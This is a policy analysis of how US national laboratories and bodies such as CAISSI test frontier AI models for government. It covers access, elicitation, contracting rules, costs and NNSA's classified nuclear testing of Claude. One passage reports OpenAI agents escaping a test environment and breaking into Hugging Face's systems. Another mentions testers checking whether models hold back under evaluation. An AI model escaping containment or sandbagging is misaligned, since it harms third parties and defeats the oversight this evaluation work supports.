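# National laboratories and dedicated public bodies as testers of AI for government

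## What testing AI for government requires, and who can do it

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Governments want evaluations of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) because governments are responsible for dealing with some of the possible harms, such as new weapons and attacks on computer networks. The companies that build the models also test them, but officials who don't want to rely only on the companies' results need tests from the small number of other people who can do them.

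The United States draws on both old laboratories and a new office. The Department of Energy (DOE) has 17 national laboratories, and contractors run nearly all of them. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design the country's nuclear weapons. The new office is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Britain has a new body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

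### One test and its ingredients

An official can't learn from any single test whether a company's unreleased model would help someone build a biological weapon. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, separates four things an evaluation may examine: the underlying model, the model set up as a working system, the safeguards, and how AI assistance changes what people can do. NTI adds that none of these directly measures biological risk. For example, a test can show that the model gives good laboratory advice, but not whether anyone with bad intentions will ask for it.

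The cheaper tests are automated benchmarks, in which software puts a fixed set of questions to the model and marks the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* covers only this type. A human uplift study comes closer to the official's question. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats such a study as a randomised controlled trial, in which people are randomly assigned to attempt a task with or without the model, and the difference in their results is the uplift. These trials are hard to do well. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which some people carried out a complex laboratory procedure with ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and others with the internet alone, but it was too small to give a statistically significant result. The method is still unsettled. CAISSI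 released draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), only on 24 November 2026, with comments open until the following February.

Every type of test requires access to the model, and the public version is not enough. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that its guardrails can hide what the underlying model is able to do. Testers therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Developers frequently give CAISI something similar, models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026).

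Access also varies in depth. With black-box access, the tester sends queries and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view inside the model, such as the probabilities it gave to each word, and white-box access gives a full view and lets the tester retrain the model. Charnock and colleagues also count information about the model and time with it as parts of access. Time is often short, and UK AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that all of this still depends in practice on the developer's discretion.

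Even a serious accident may not change that. When OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked in OpenAI's offices for six days. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. The paper's experiments suggest that more data or computing power can sometimes make up for shallow access. This worked better for measuring bias than for catching a developer who passes off false answers as the model's own, where access was decisive. None of the experiments concerned weapons, so they give a weapons tester reason to negotiate for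 access, data and computing power, but don't show how much of one would make up for a lack of another.

Testing also requires people who can draw out a model's full ability, a process specialists call elicitation. A low score can mean that the model can't do the task or that the tester didn't know how to get it to. Skilled testers reword the request, give the model tools, let it try again, and read its written reasoning for signs that it is refusing or holding back. Testers who do this badly produce false negatives, telling officials that a dangerous model is safe.

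Elicitation is no use without subject experts who know the real threat. An AI engineer can get a model to give a long, confident answer about growing a pathogen without knowing whether it would work. Signature Science, a company that sells such expertise to CAISSI, says its chemical and biological threat experts look for bad science in the answers and for hard-to-find information that could let a malicious person do expert-level work. That is a vendor's account of its own product, but it shows why a good general biologist may not be enough. The expert has to know what is already in the textbooks and which steps have stopped people from making weapons.

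Those experts also have to help write private test questions. A published question can end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then give the right answer from memory. Publishing a good list of weapons questions would also show a weapon-maker what to find out. The list becomes less useful as models improve, so testers need new questions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues for publicly funded institutes that would keep producing new test suites, with programs to find, recruit and pay elite professionals to work on them.

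Computing power for testing costs relatively little, because the tester doesn't have to train the model. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), estimates the cost at millions of dollars a year, depending on the size of the effort. A closed model usually runs on its developer's machines, but the tester has to find machines for an open-weight model, which anyone may download. NIST has sought companies that could host and run such models for CAISSI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*.

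Some of the work needs cleared staff and secure rooms. This is clearest for nuclear weapons, because US law treats their design information as secret from the moment someone produces it. A tester without the right clearance therefore can't write the hardest questions or mark the answers. The model itself also needs protection. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) includes theft of the model and bypassing of its safeguards among seven kinds of security risk that come with outside testing. The study, which Google supported, covers private evaluators and leaves out government regulators, but the risk of theft probably applies to both.

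Finally, someone has to turn the results into advice. If the model answers 70% of the private questions correctly, the official needs to know how sure the testers are of that number, what a competent person with a search engine would score, and whether the gap is a reason to ask the company to wait. The adviser can't look up the answer, because NIST still lists uncertainty, baselines and how to act on results among the open questions of AI measurement.

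### Why neither kind of tester starts complete

A weapons laboratory and a newly formed AI team start with different items on this list. The table shows roughly what each has before hiring or borrowing staff.

| What the test needs | Weapons laboratory | New AI team |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the unreleased model | Only if the developer agrees | Only if the developer agrees, but arranging it is part of the team's job |
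| People who can draw out full ability | Some, mostly busy with AI for science | Yes, if it can pay them |
| Subject experts on the threat | Yes, above all on nuclear weapons | Few or none |
| Private test questions | Has the knowledge to write them | Knows how to build a test, lacks the content |
| Computing power | Supercomputers on site | Has to buy or borrow it |
| Cleared staff and secure rooms | Yes | Few at first |
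| Someone to turn results into advice | Used to advising DOE on weapons | Closer to AI policy, with no track record |

The laboratory column needs some qualification. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) claims a leading role in adversarial testing of AI models against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and also mentions AI testbeds and supercomputers. It is a publicity page and gives no information about how many people do the testing or how good they are at it. FAS, which wants a new institution and so has a reason to find fault with existing ones, describes the AI efforts at Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley (the latter not a weapons laboratory) as aimed mainly at speeding up scientific discovery. Using a model to design materials is related to getting a model to provide information it normally refuses to give, but a person can be skilled at one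 and not the other. The laboratories' weapons experts also have existing duties, which may limit their time for testing.

The AI team has the opposite problem. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI as small but home to some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. But CAISI has no staff of weapons designers and gets its subject experts from elsewhere. Specialists from other agencies take part in evaluations and give feedback through a taskforce it convenes, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), and it buys help from companies such as Signature Science. A NIST (2026) slide on CAISI's work lists coordinating other agencies and assessing models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, but doesn't include nuclear weapons.

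### Who employs the testers

Governments can fill the gaps in several ways, and the differences between them come down largely to whose payroll the testers are on.

Testers in a civil-service office are government employees. A minister or agency head can tell them what to work on next week, but the office must follow the government's hiring and pay rules. FAS estimates that at AI companies, new PhD graduates often earn twice the general federal pay cap, and senior researchers often earn at least five times the cap.

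At a contractor-run national laboratory, the government typically owns the site and pays for the work, while a university, company or consortium employs the scientists. Most of DOE's laboratories are also federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which outside organisations run under long-term agreements with a sponsoring agency.

Other FFRDCs have no such ties to DOE and vary widely in size and purpose. Carnegie Mellon University runs the Software Engineering Institute for the Defense Department, with about 700 staff and roughly $130 million a year. NIST sponsors a much smaller one for cybersecurity, which the nonprofit MITRE manages. FAS wants an FFRDC for AI mainly because FFRDCs can pay closer to market rates than civil-service offices can.

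A commercial contractor sells a defined service. Signature Science's arrangement with CAISSI is a basic ordering agreement, which sets terms in advance so that the agency can place orders as needed. The company may have other customers, including AI developers.

A dedicated testing body is one that exists to evaluate AI, whoever employs its staff. It may be legally separate or a unit inside a ministry or agency, so the label can overlap with the others. CAISSI, for example, is both a dedicated testing body and a civil-service office in a much older agency.

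The choice between laboratories and a dedicated body is therefore one of degree. CAISSI already borrows experts, hires a contractor and looks for outside computers. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) proposes another mixed arrangement, in which the National AI Research Resource, a public program that gives researchers computing power, would host models in a sealed-off facility and CAISSI would direct the testing. Even with a dedicated body, a government has to decide how much of the work to keep in-house. If it relies on its laboratories instead, it needs somebody in government who understands the results.

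### Five questions about expertise

Expertise is accessible to an agency if the agency can direct the experts' work, get their help in time, learn what they find without censorship, and still rely on them later. It isn't enough that someone employs the experts. Five questions test whether expertise is accessible in this sense.

1. Can government direct the experts? Outside evaluations typically happen when the developer opts in or pays for them, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), and an official can't count on those evaluators to take up the government's question. Tight control has its own cost, though. FAS cites a panel of experts who thought that the best sponsors of FFRDCs set the research objectives and let the laboratory choose the methods, and it notes complaints of micromanagement after DOE tightened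 its oversight.

2. How soon can they start? If the developer allows a week before release, the contract, the clearances and the questions have to exist already. Creating an institution takes far longer. NIST gave notice of its cybersecurity FFRDC in April 2013 and MITRE won the final contract in September 2014, about 17 months later. An AI center on that schedule would miss several generations of models before its first test.

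3. Are they current with frontier models? Knowledge of how a pathogen spreads ages slowly. Knowledge of how to get the best out of a model can go stale in months, and the surest way to keep it fresh is to test new models regularly. By May 2026 CAISSI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that remained unreleased. A laboratory team that gets one contract a year would have trouble keeping up, however good its physicists.

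4. Does their knowledge survive a change of contract, budget or leader? Some of it is in documents and software, but a lot is in people's heads, and people leave. Dedicated bodies are not safe on this count. Transformer reports that in April 2026 the White House removed CAISSI's newly chosen head, Collin Burns, four days into the job. In Britain, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two changes to UK AISI's mandate in 15 months.

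5. Will unwelcome results reach those who decide? A report can fail to arrive because someone holds it back, or it can arrive and make no difference. Transformer describes both at CAISSI. The administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, and when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CAISSI's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision. This question pulls against the one about direction. Officials who can tell a tester what to examine are often able to tell the same tester to keep quiet, while a laboratory at arm's length may find it easier to write an awkward report and harder to get anyone to read it.

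## How an agency hires a national laboratory

A federal agency that wants a national laboratory to test an AI model usually makes its agreement with the Department of Energy (DOE), not with the laboratory. DOE already has a contract with the organisation that runs the laboratory, and it adds the other agency's work and money to that contract. If CAISI hired a laboratory this way, it would depend on both its own agreement with DOE and DOE's contract with that organisation, which CAISI had no part in writing.

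### The contract to run the laboratory

DOE hires operators for 16 of its 17 laboratories under management and operating contracts, according to *National Laboratories* (2013), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. DOE's own employees do the work at the 17th, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. A DOE office of federal officials oversees each operator and handles the approval of outside customers' orders.

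Laboratories that are FFRDCs must follow further rules. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* section reserves that status for centers that meet a special long-term research need that an agency's own staff or ordinary contractors can't meet as well. The agency that funds and manages the center is its sponsor. Anyone else who pays for particular work there is a "nonsponsor", as CAISSI would be at any DOE laboratory.

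An FFRDC gets closer access to government than an ordinary contractor, including access to sensitive and proprietary data. In return it must be objective and independent, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. A DOE laboratory's sponsor is DOE even when another agency pays for the test, so an agency that wanted to keep a result from DOE would have to go somewhere else.

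Preserving expertise is a stated aim of these rules. The Federal Acquisition Regulation encourages long relationships with FFRDCs because continuity attracts good staff, and because a center with a stable sponsor can keep up with its field, learn what the sponsor needs and respond quickly. This is probably the best legal argument for using laboratories as testers. But the policy is meant to preserve the expertise a sponsor needs for its own missions. It gives Los Alamos no reason to keep a team of AI testers together between orders from CAISI, unless DOE decides that AI testing is one of the laboratory's jobs.

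The sponsor and the operator must put their relationship in writing. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Sponsoring agreements* section, the agreement must state the center's purpose, provide for ending the agreement in an orderly way, and say whether the center may work for nonsponsors, and within what limits. It must also forbid the center to compete with private firms for federal contracts, except for a contract to operate an FFRDC, though the parent organisation can still bid through its other businesses. The agreement lasts at most five years, and the sponsor can renew it for up to five more after a review. SamSearch's *Reviewing FFRDC's*, a commercial summary of the regulation, describes this review as a comprehensive look at whether the sponsor still uses and needs the center. At DOE, the management contract is itself the sponsoring agreement, under a December 2024 clause in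 the Federal Acquisition Regulations System's *Federally funded research and development center sponsoring agreement*.

These rules have long been in section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, but the rewrite shown in the regulation's *Research and Development Contracting* (2025) moves them to a new Subpart 35.4. The new headings cover the same subjects, including reviews, termination and a limit on creating new centers. DOE's main order on work for other agencies, from August 2026, still cites section 35.017.

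### One order, step by step

The Department of Energy calls the work that its laboratories do for outside customers Strategic Partnership Projects, formerly Work for Others. *Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026), an order that the deputy secretary approved on 5 August, sets the rules for federal customers. CAISI might, for example, want Lawrence Livermore to find out whether an unreleased model could help someone make a chemical weapon.

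An order typically starts informally. GAO describes agencies learning what a laboratory can do from its scientists or website, then opening negotiations. CAISI couldn't put this test out to bid and invite Livermore to take part, because DOE forbids its laboratories to compete against other bidders. A laboratory may answer another agency's general call for research proposals, but only if the call is for basic or applied research and reviewers choose on merit. CAISI could fund research on evaluation methods that way, but a test of one particular model would be hard to fit under such a call.

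CAISSI needs legal authority to buy from another agency. The usual authority is the Economy Act of 1932, which, according to GAO, applies when the private sector can't do the work as conveniently or cheaply and the order is in the government's best interests. CAISSI must confirm in writing that the order complies with that act or another authority and meets federal rules on competition. It must also state that, to the best of its knowledge, the work won't put the laboratory in direct competition with American companies.

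The last statement could be hard to justify for chemical threats, because Signature Science already sells CAISI expertise in them. Officials would need to explain what Livermore can do that a company can't, and they might cite its classified knowledge or secure computers. The question would hardly come up for a test on nuclear weapon design.

Before DOE accepts an agency's order, a federal official, normally the laboratory's contracting officer, has to certify that the work fits the missions of DOE and the laboratory, won't harm DOE's own programs there, won't compete directly with the private sector, and won't leave DOE with a burden in the future. DOE's directive calls this certification an inherently governmental function, so the laboratory's operator can't do it.

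To save time on later projects, the contracting officer can approve a "master scope of work" that describes a type of project in advance. The operator can then decide that a new project falls within it, subject to federal review. CAISSI would benefit from asking for a master scope on AI testing before it has a model to test. Classified work can use a master scope only with specific approval from a federal security authority, so the tests that most need a weapons laboratory may also be the hardest to speed up.

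Some projects need further reviews. DOE's intelligence office has to approve intelligence-related work, and a DOE oversight committee has to approve work in special access programs, which have tighter secrecy rules than other classified work. The rules that protect research subjects would apply to a human uplift trial, even a secret one.

DOE encourages umbrella agreements, which settle the general terms with a customer once so that later orders can be short. Each order still needs its own statement of work. For an AI test, this would have to cover which model the laboratory gets, what level of access it has, where the model runs, and what the final report should contain.

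The older text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation on research contracts distinguishes between paying for effort and paying for a finished product, and warns officials not to mix the wording of the two. CAISSI might want both six experts to probe the model for 12 weeks and a reusable set of questions at the end. If the contract covers only the experts' time, CAISSI may get a good report but not the set of questions.

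The description of the work should also allow for change. DOE must repeat its certification when a modification goes beyond the original scope, but not when only the schedule or cost changes. If the order names one model and the developer replaces it halfway through, testing the replacement might count as new work. An order to test "models from this developer during the year" would avoid the problem.

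CAISSI sends its funds to DOE, and the contracting officer adds the funds and the work to the laboratory's management contract. The operator can then draw the money under that contract without first submitting an invoice for review. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2025) identifies this arrangement as a risk across more than $36 billion of facilities contracts in 2023.

Livermore's operator decides whether to subcontract any of the work and chooses the subcontractors. If it has chemists but too few people skilled at eliciting an AI model's capabilities, it could hire an outside AI firm, and DOE's order would not give CAISI the right to choose that firm. DOE treats equipment bought for the project like its own property until the parties dispose of it as they agreed. When the work ends, the laboratory delivers whatever report is required under the statement of work.

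### Homeland Security has an easier way in

Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security more direct access to the national laboratories when it created the department in 2002. Under the U.S. Code's *Utilization of Department of Energy national laboratories and sites*, the department can become a joint sponsor of a laboratory, sign a contract with it directly, use the ordinary arrangement for outside customers, or use any other method the law provides.

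A joint sponsor is closer to an owner than a customer, although DOE stays in the lead. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Utilization of Department of Energy National Laboratories and Sites*, the laboratories can take on Homeland Security's work in the same way as their other missions. *6 U.S.C. § 189* places an office in Homeland Security's science directorate to coordinate the department's use of the laboratories. The Secretary of Energy must coordinate related research with Homeland Security. A separate DOE order, not the August 2026 order on Strategic Partnership Projects, covers work that Homeland Security funds directly.

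CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so it doesn't have Homeland Security's special access to the laboratories. It could ask Homeland Security to place an order and share the results, but Homeland Security would then be the customer and decide what to ask. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a different privilege. A 1974 law requires other agencies to provide the research services it needs, and the commission pays for them. Congress has therefore twice given an agency responsible for safety or security better access to the laboratories than an ordinary customer has, and it could do the same for an AI tester. The general FFRDC rules also allow several agencies to sponsor one center if one of them agrees to be the primary sponsor.

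### When an AI company deals with a laboratory

An AI company can work with a laboratory without going through CAISI. They usually do joint work under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which Congress opened to contractor-run laboratories in 1989. Both sides contribute people, equipment or knowledge. The company may also contribute money, but the laboratory may not pay the company. In an AI project, the company might provide the model and its engineers, and the laboratory might provide its weapons experts. By law, the parties may keep commercially valuable results from the public for up to five years.

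A company that only wants to buy a service can instead place an order under the Department of Energy's *Non-Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026), which has rules like those for federal customers. The operator can approve low-risk work within a scope DOE has already accepted, but DOE reviews riskier projects, including those that pose risks to national security. DOE would almost certainly review a weapons test on a frontier model. The laboratory must protect proprietary information that the company has properly marked, and the company normally has to indemnify the government and the operator against product liability claims arising from the agreement.

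Under either type of agreement, the developer is the partner or customer, and CAISSI isn't a party. DOE will know about the project, but officials elsewhere may see the findings only if the agreement lets the laboratory share them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using FFRDCs as independent assessors, partly because limits on outside work keep them free of developers' money. The proposal concerns centers that work for the Defense Department, and its reasoning is harder to apply to DOE laboratories, which can take a developer's money under the right agreement.

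### What one evaluation might cost

A federal customer pays the full cost of its order, including salaries, other direct costs and a share of the laboratory's overhead. That overhead can include a contribution to research that the laboratory chooses for itself. The customer also pays a federal administrative charge. The Department of Energy's *Pricing of Departmental Materials and Services* (2026) sets this charge at 1% of the other costs for money committed since 1 October 2025. The law allows up to 3%, which was the earlier rate according to the department's proposed rule, *General Policy for Pricing and Charging for Materials and Services* (2026).

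This illustrative example assumes that six staff work on one evaluation for 12 weeks, that each staff member costs $450,000 a year with overhead, and that computing costs $150,000.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 6 × $450,000 × 12/52 | about $623,000 |
| Computing | assumed | $150,000 |
| Administrative charge | 1% of $773,000 | about $8,000 |
| Total | | about $781,000 |

At that price, a $10 million budget covers 12 evaluations, with about $630,000 left over. The old 3% charge would have added about $15,000 to the price of each evaluation, and the budget would still have covered 12.

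The $450,000 a year is an assumption, not a published rate. It affects the total far more than the administrative charge does, because staff make up about four-fifths of the total. At $350,000 a year the same budget would buy 15 evaluations, and at $550,000 it would buy 10. The price also excludes anything CAISSI spends on its own staff to arrange the test and interpret the result.

The example also leaves out timing. One team of six could do at most four evaluations a year, so 12 would take three teams, or 18 people, who would all have to be free when a developer was ready. CAISSI could instead pay to keep one team on call all year, which would cost about $2.7 million before computing, regardless of how many models it tested. This may be better value if access comes at short notice, but it looks worse in a budget because CAISSI would be paying for some time when the team had nothing to test.

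Some DOE research facilities charge no access fee to outside scientists who will publish their results, but a tester using a weapons laboratory has to pay even if it plans to publish. According to the proposed pricing rule, a recent change in the law requires outsiders to pay for using the weapons laboratories, and DOE interprets this to mean they must pay the full cost.

### Where an order can fail

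Most agencies get their budgets a year at a time, which can put an order's funding at risk. Under the Economy Act, if DOE hasn't committed a customer's funds to the work before the appropriation expires, the customer may lose them for that order. If an approval slips from August to October, CAISI could therefore lose the money as well as time. DOE also approves a yearly level of outside work for each site, and the site's federal managers have to request an increase if orders are likely to exceed it. AI tests would count toward the same limit as work for the laboratory's other customers. GAO found that most of the outside federal work in fiscal year 2012 was for the Defense Department.

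DOE's own work also takes priority at its laboratories. DOE can refuse an order that would harm its programs, and those programs need the people who know most about nuclear weapons. In a report to Congress, which GAO cites, DOE argued that outside work helps laboratories keep good scientists busy when mission-critical work has slowed. This suggests that outsiders will find the experts easiest to hire when DOE needs them least. If a crisis made CAISI need nuclear experts urgently, DOE might well need them at the same time.

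DOE's order sets no deadline for approval, and documented approval times are hard to find, so an agency planning a test can't safely assume how many weeks approval will take. DOE seems to regard delay as a problem. Its order bars field offices from adding their own requirements that make the review more burdensome, and from holding up a project while they notify headquarters. According to ExecutiveGov's *Chris Wright Reforms DOE Permitting Rules for National Labs*, the Energy Secretary has also ordered a working group to look for new timelines and procedures for partnership projects and CRADAs. In a defence law for the 2013 fiscal year, Congress had already asked DOE to streamline CRADA approvals.

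Officials can ask for an exemption from the order in a national emergency. That might help after a serious attack, but a developer's plan to release a model in three weeks probably wouldn't qualify. An agency that expects regular tests can instead agree on the general terms, scope and security arrangements beforehand, so that it only has to add each new model and its funding.

Rights to data are the least settled part of the arrangement. DOE's order for federal customers has no rule on who may keep or reuse a set of test questions. DOE's standard management contracts generally give the government ownership of data that the operator first produces under the contract, but that doesn't determine which agency can hold or use the data. CAISSI might pay for questions that stay on a computer at Livermore, where CAISSI's staff can't run them against the next model. If the questions contain classified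 weapons information, CAISSI also needs staff with security clearances and an approved place to store the questions before it can take a copy.

An agreement for an AI test should specify who receives the questions, the marking guide, the software and the record of the model's answers. It should also specify whether the laboratory may use the questions for another customer. If the laboratory later shares them with the developer under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), they lose much of their value as a private test. The developer will have its own demands about the model and any information it has marked as proprietary. These points are easier to settle before the work starts than after an unwelcome result.

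### What auditors have found

For decades, auditors have reviewed how DOE handles outside work, mostly checking its procedures and costs rather than the quality of the science. GAO's *Energy Management* (1993) reports that oversight had improved since a 1989 review found significant weaknesses in DOE's controls. The program cost about $2 billion in fiscal year 1992. According to GAO's 2013 review, it still cost about $2 billion a year between 2008 and 2012, but its share of the laboratories' total work fell from 17% to about 13%. In 2012 it included more than 6,500 projects, and 88% of the work was for other federal agencies.

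That review found that federal officials weren't always judging each project themselves, as they were supposed to. Site offices at 8 of the 17 laboratories told GAO that the laboratory had made the judgments and that the offices hadn't checked them independently before approving the work. DOE responded in June 2014 by reminding its contracting officers that they couldn't delegate the decision.

The master scope of work in the 2026 order permits something close to the practice GAO criticised. An operator can again decide that a project qualifies, although a federal official must have approved the category first and can review the decision. This mostly helps AI testers, because it gives them a way to start quickly, but DOE officials may look less closely at whether an individual test competes with private firms or takes people from other work.

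GAO's findings on cost are directly relevant to what a customer like CAISSI would pay. At 12 of the 17 laboratories, GAO found limited or no written procedures for drawing up project budgets or for charging costs to projects under way. DOE's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, had found in 2013 that one laboratory undercharged outside customers by an estimated $400,000 because it charged the costs of administering their projects to DOE's own. An agency can't rely on such errors being in its favour. DOE responded in August 2018 with a new pricing order that required reviews every two years to check, among other things, whether the written procedures existed.

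DOE generally agreed with the 2013 report, but GAO closed two of its recommendations as not implemented. GAO wanted annual summaries of outside work, but in 2016 DOE dropped that requirement and chose to report as needed. GAO also wanted measures of whether the program met its objectives. DOE answered that it had no say over the number, direction or goals of the projects, and in April 2017 it planned no further action. The lack of annual summaries and performance measures helps to explain why an agency can't easily compare laboratories as suppliers.

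Subcontracts are even harder to track. GAO's *Department of Energy Contracting* (2019) found that contractors on DOE's 24 largest prime contracts passed on about $6.9 billion, nearly 30% of the total, to subcontractors in fiscal year 2016. The Energy Communities Alliance's *GAO publishes report on DOE need to strengthen subcontracting oversight* (2019), which summarizes the same review, adds that more than $3.4 billion in subcontract costs had gone without required audits over ten years. Both figures cover far more than laboratories and testing, but they matter to a customer whose laboratory might hire an AI firm for part of the job.

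Exchange Monitor (2026) reports on a more recent audit, in which the Inspector General examined Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's professional and consulting agreements. The Inspector General questioned about $2.7 million in payments because the laboratory had paid some invoices that lacked enough detail. The laboratory also hadn't always obtained the required conflict-of-interest disclosures, and some employees had handled two or more subcontracting duties that separate people should have handled. The laboratory agreed to all the recommendations.

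## What the national laboratories have tested

The best-documented test of a frontier model by DOE's weapons specialists came from a partnership rather than an order from another agency. The partners were Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons and for countering nuclear proliferation. Los Alamos has also run a biology experiment with OpenAI, and Lawrence Livermore has built two testing tools for the companies that run the power grid.

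### NNSA's tests of Claude

NNSA and Anthropic have had a formal partnership since February 2024, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reports that testing started that April. NNSA's specialists first "red-teamed" Claude 3 Sonnet, or tried to make it fail, to see whether it could help someone develop a nuclear weapon.

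The work took place in a top secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. The secrecy was useful because a specialist checking an answer about weapon design may have to type classified details into the model or write notes on what it got wrong, and can't do either on an ordinary commercial website.

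The pilot was due to run through February 2025, which allowed NNSA to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet too. Anthropic had already released that model to the public in June 2024. Testing after release can still lead to better safeguards, but it comes too late to inform the initial decision to release the model.

Anthropic told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. In February 2026 its policy was still not to publish the results. Anthropic gets only "high-level metrics and guidance" from NNSA. For example, if Claude got a difficult step in a weapon calculation right, NNSA might be able to tell the company that the model had become more worrying in some broad area. It could not say which answer was correct, because confirming the answer could give away a secret. Anthropic's engineers would then have to fix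 the problem without knowing which answer had raised the concern.

The company relied heavily on this arrangement because it ran no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own. Its system card for Opus 4.6 has many pages on biological weapons, with methods, thresholds and scores. For example, the model scored 48% on a virology test where human experts averaged 22%. The nuclear entry is one paragraph with no scores, so the public has to trust that NNSA tested the model well and that Anthropic acted on what NNSA reported.

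It's also hard to tell how much of the work any one laboratory did. Anthropic credits NNSA's staff with the red-teaming and thanks DOE's national laboratories for collaborating, but doesn't name the laboratories. The case is therefore better evidence about NNSA and its laboratories as a group than about a single laboratory such as Los Alamos.

The partnership between NNSA and Anthropic survived a change of president. In October 2024 President Biden told DOE and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. After the November election, Axios wrote that it was unclear whether such partnerships would last under President Trump. NNSA and Anthropic were still working together in the summer of 2025, and had by then put their results to use.

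### Turning classified knowledge into a filter

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, which is software that sorts things into categories, as a spam filter does with email. It separates conversations with Claude that suggest someone is trying to develop a nuclear weapon from those about harmless matters such as nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

NNSA couldn't tell Anthropic everything it knew about what a dangerous conversation looks like, and Anthropic had to protect the privacy of the users whose conversations it held. Anthropic says that working within these limits was harder than the technical work.

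NNSA first drew on a year of red-teaming to write a list of indicators, or signs that a conversation may be about building a weapon. It wrote the list at a classification level it could share with Anthropic's staff, who used the list to build the classifier. Anthropic then used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some harmless. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic made changes in response, and they repeated the cycle.

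The method works because someone can use an indicator without knowing the reason for it. A customs officer can stop shipments of a listed part without knowing what the part does in a weapon. Anthropic's staff could likewise train the classifier to flag certain questions without learning the correct answers.

But some indicators are themselves secret. If a question about an obscure material suggested that the user had found a workable design, adding that material to the list would reveal its importance to every reader. NNSA would probably have to leave that indicator out. A filter built this way may therefore be weakest against the best-informed users, although they also need the least help from a chatbot.

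Once Anthropic had the classifier, it could screen conversations without asking NNSA about each one. The company also promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters with NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could do this easily (*Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). They would still need help from NNSA staff, whose time is limited.

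### What the 96% figure covers

Anthropic reports that in preliminary testing the classifier labelled 96.2% of the artificial prompts correctly. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. The test set had more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop.

These percentages also reveal roughly what was in the test set. All the errors were missed harmful prompts. They came to 3.8% of the whole set and 5.2% of the harmful prompts, so harmful prompts must have made up about 73% of the set (3.8 ÷ 5.2). For a set of exactly 300 prompts, the results would have looked roughly like this:

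| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 208 | 11 | 219 |
| Harmless prompts | 0 | 81 | 81 |

This mix is very different from real conversations about nuclear subjects, nearly all of which are presumably harmless. The overall accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to how useful the classifier is. If 1% of conversations were harmful, a filter that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

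The false-alarm rate matters more, and 81 harmless prompts are too few to measure it well. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would have about a 44% chance of getting through 81 of them without a mistake. If 100,000 people talked to Claude about nuclear subjects and 10 of them wanted to build a weapon, the classifier would probably catch nine or all ten of them, but at that rate it would also flag about 1,000 harmless conversations, all of which would need review.

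Anthropic took the absence of false alarms as a sign that the classifier wouldn't flag legitimate discussions, but false alarms appeared when it tried the classifier on a share of real Claude traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that its artificial prompts were clear examples of each type and that real conversations are often harder to label.

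The evidence that the classifier catches real misuse is thinner. Some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts, and the classifier flagged them. That is a fair blind test, but the announcement gives no detection rate for real traffic. Such a rate would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

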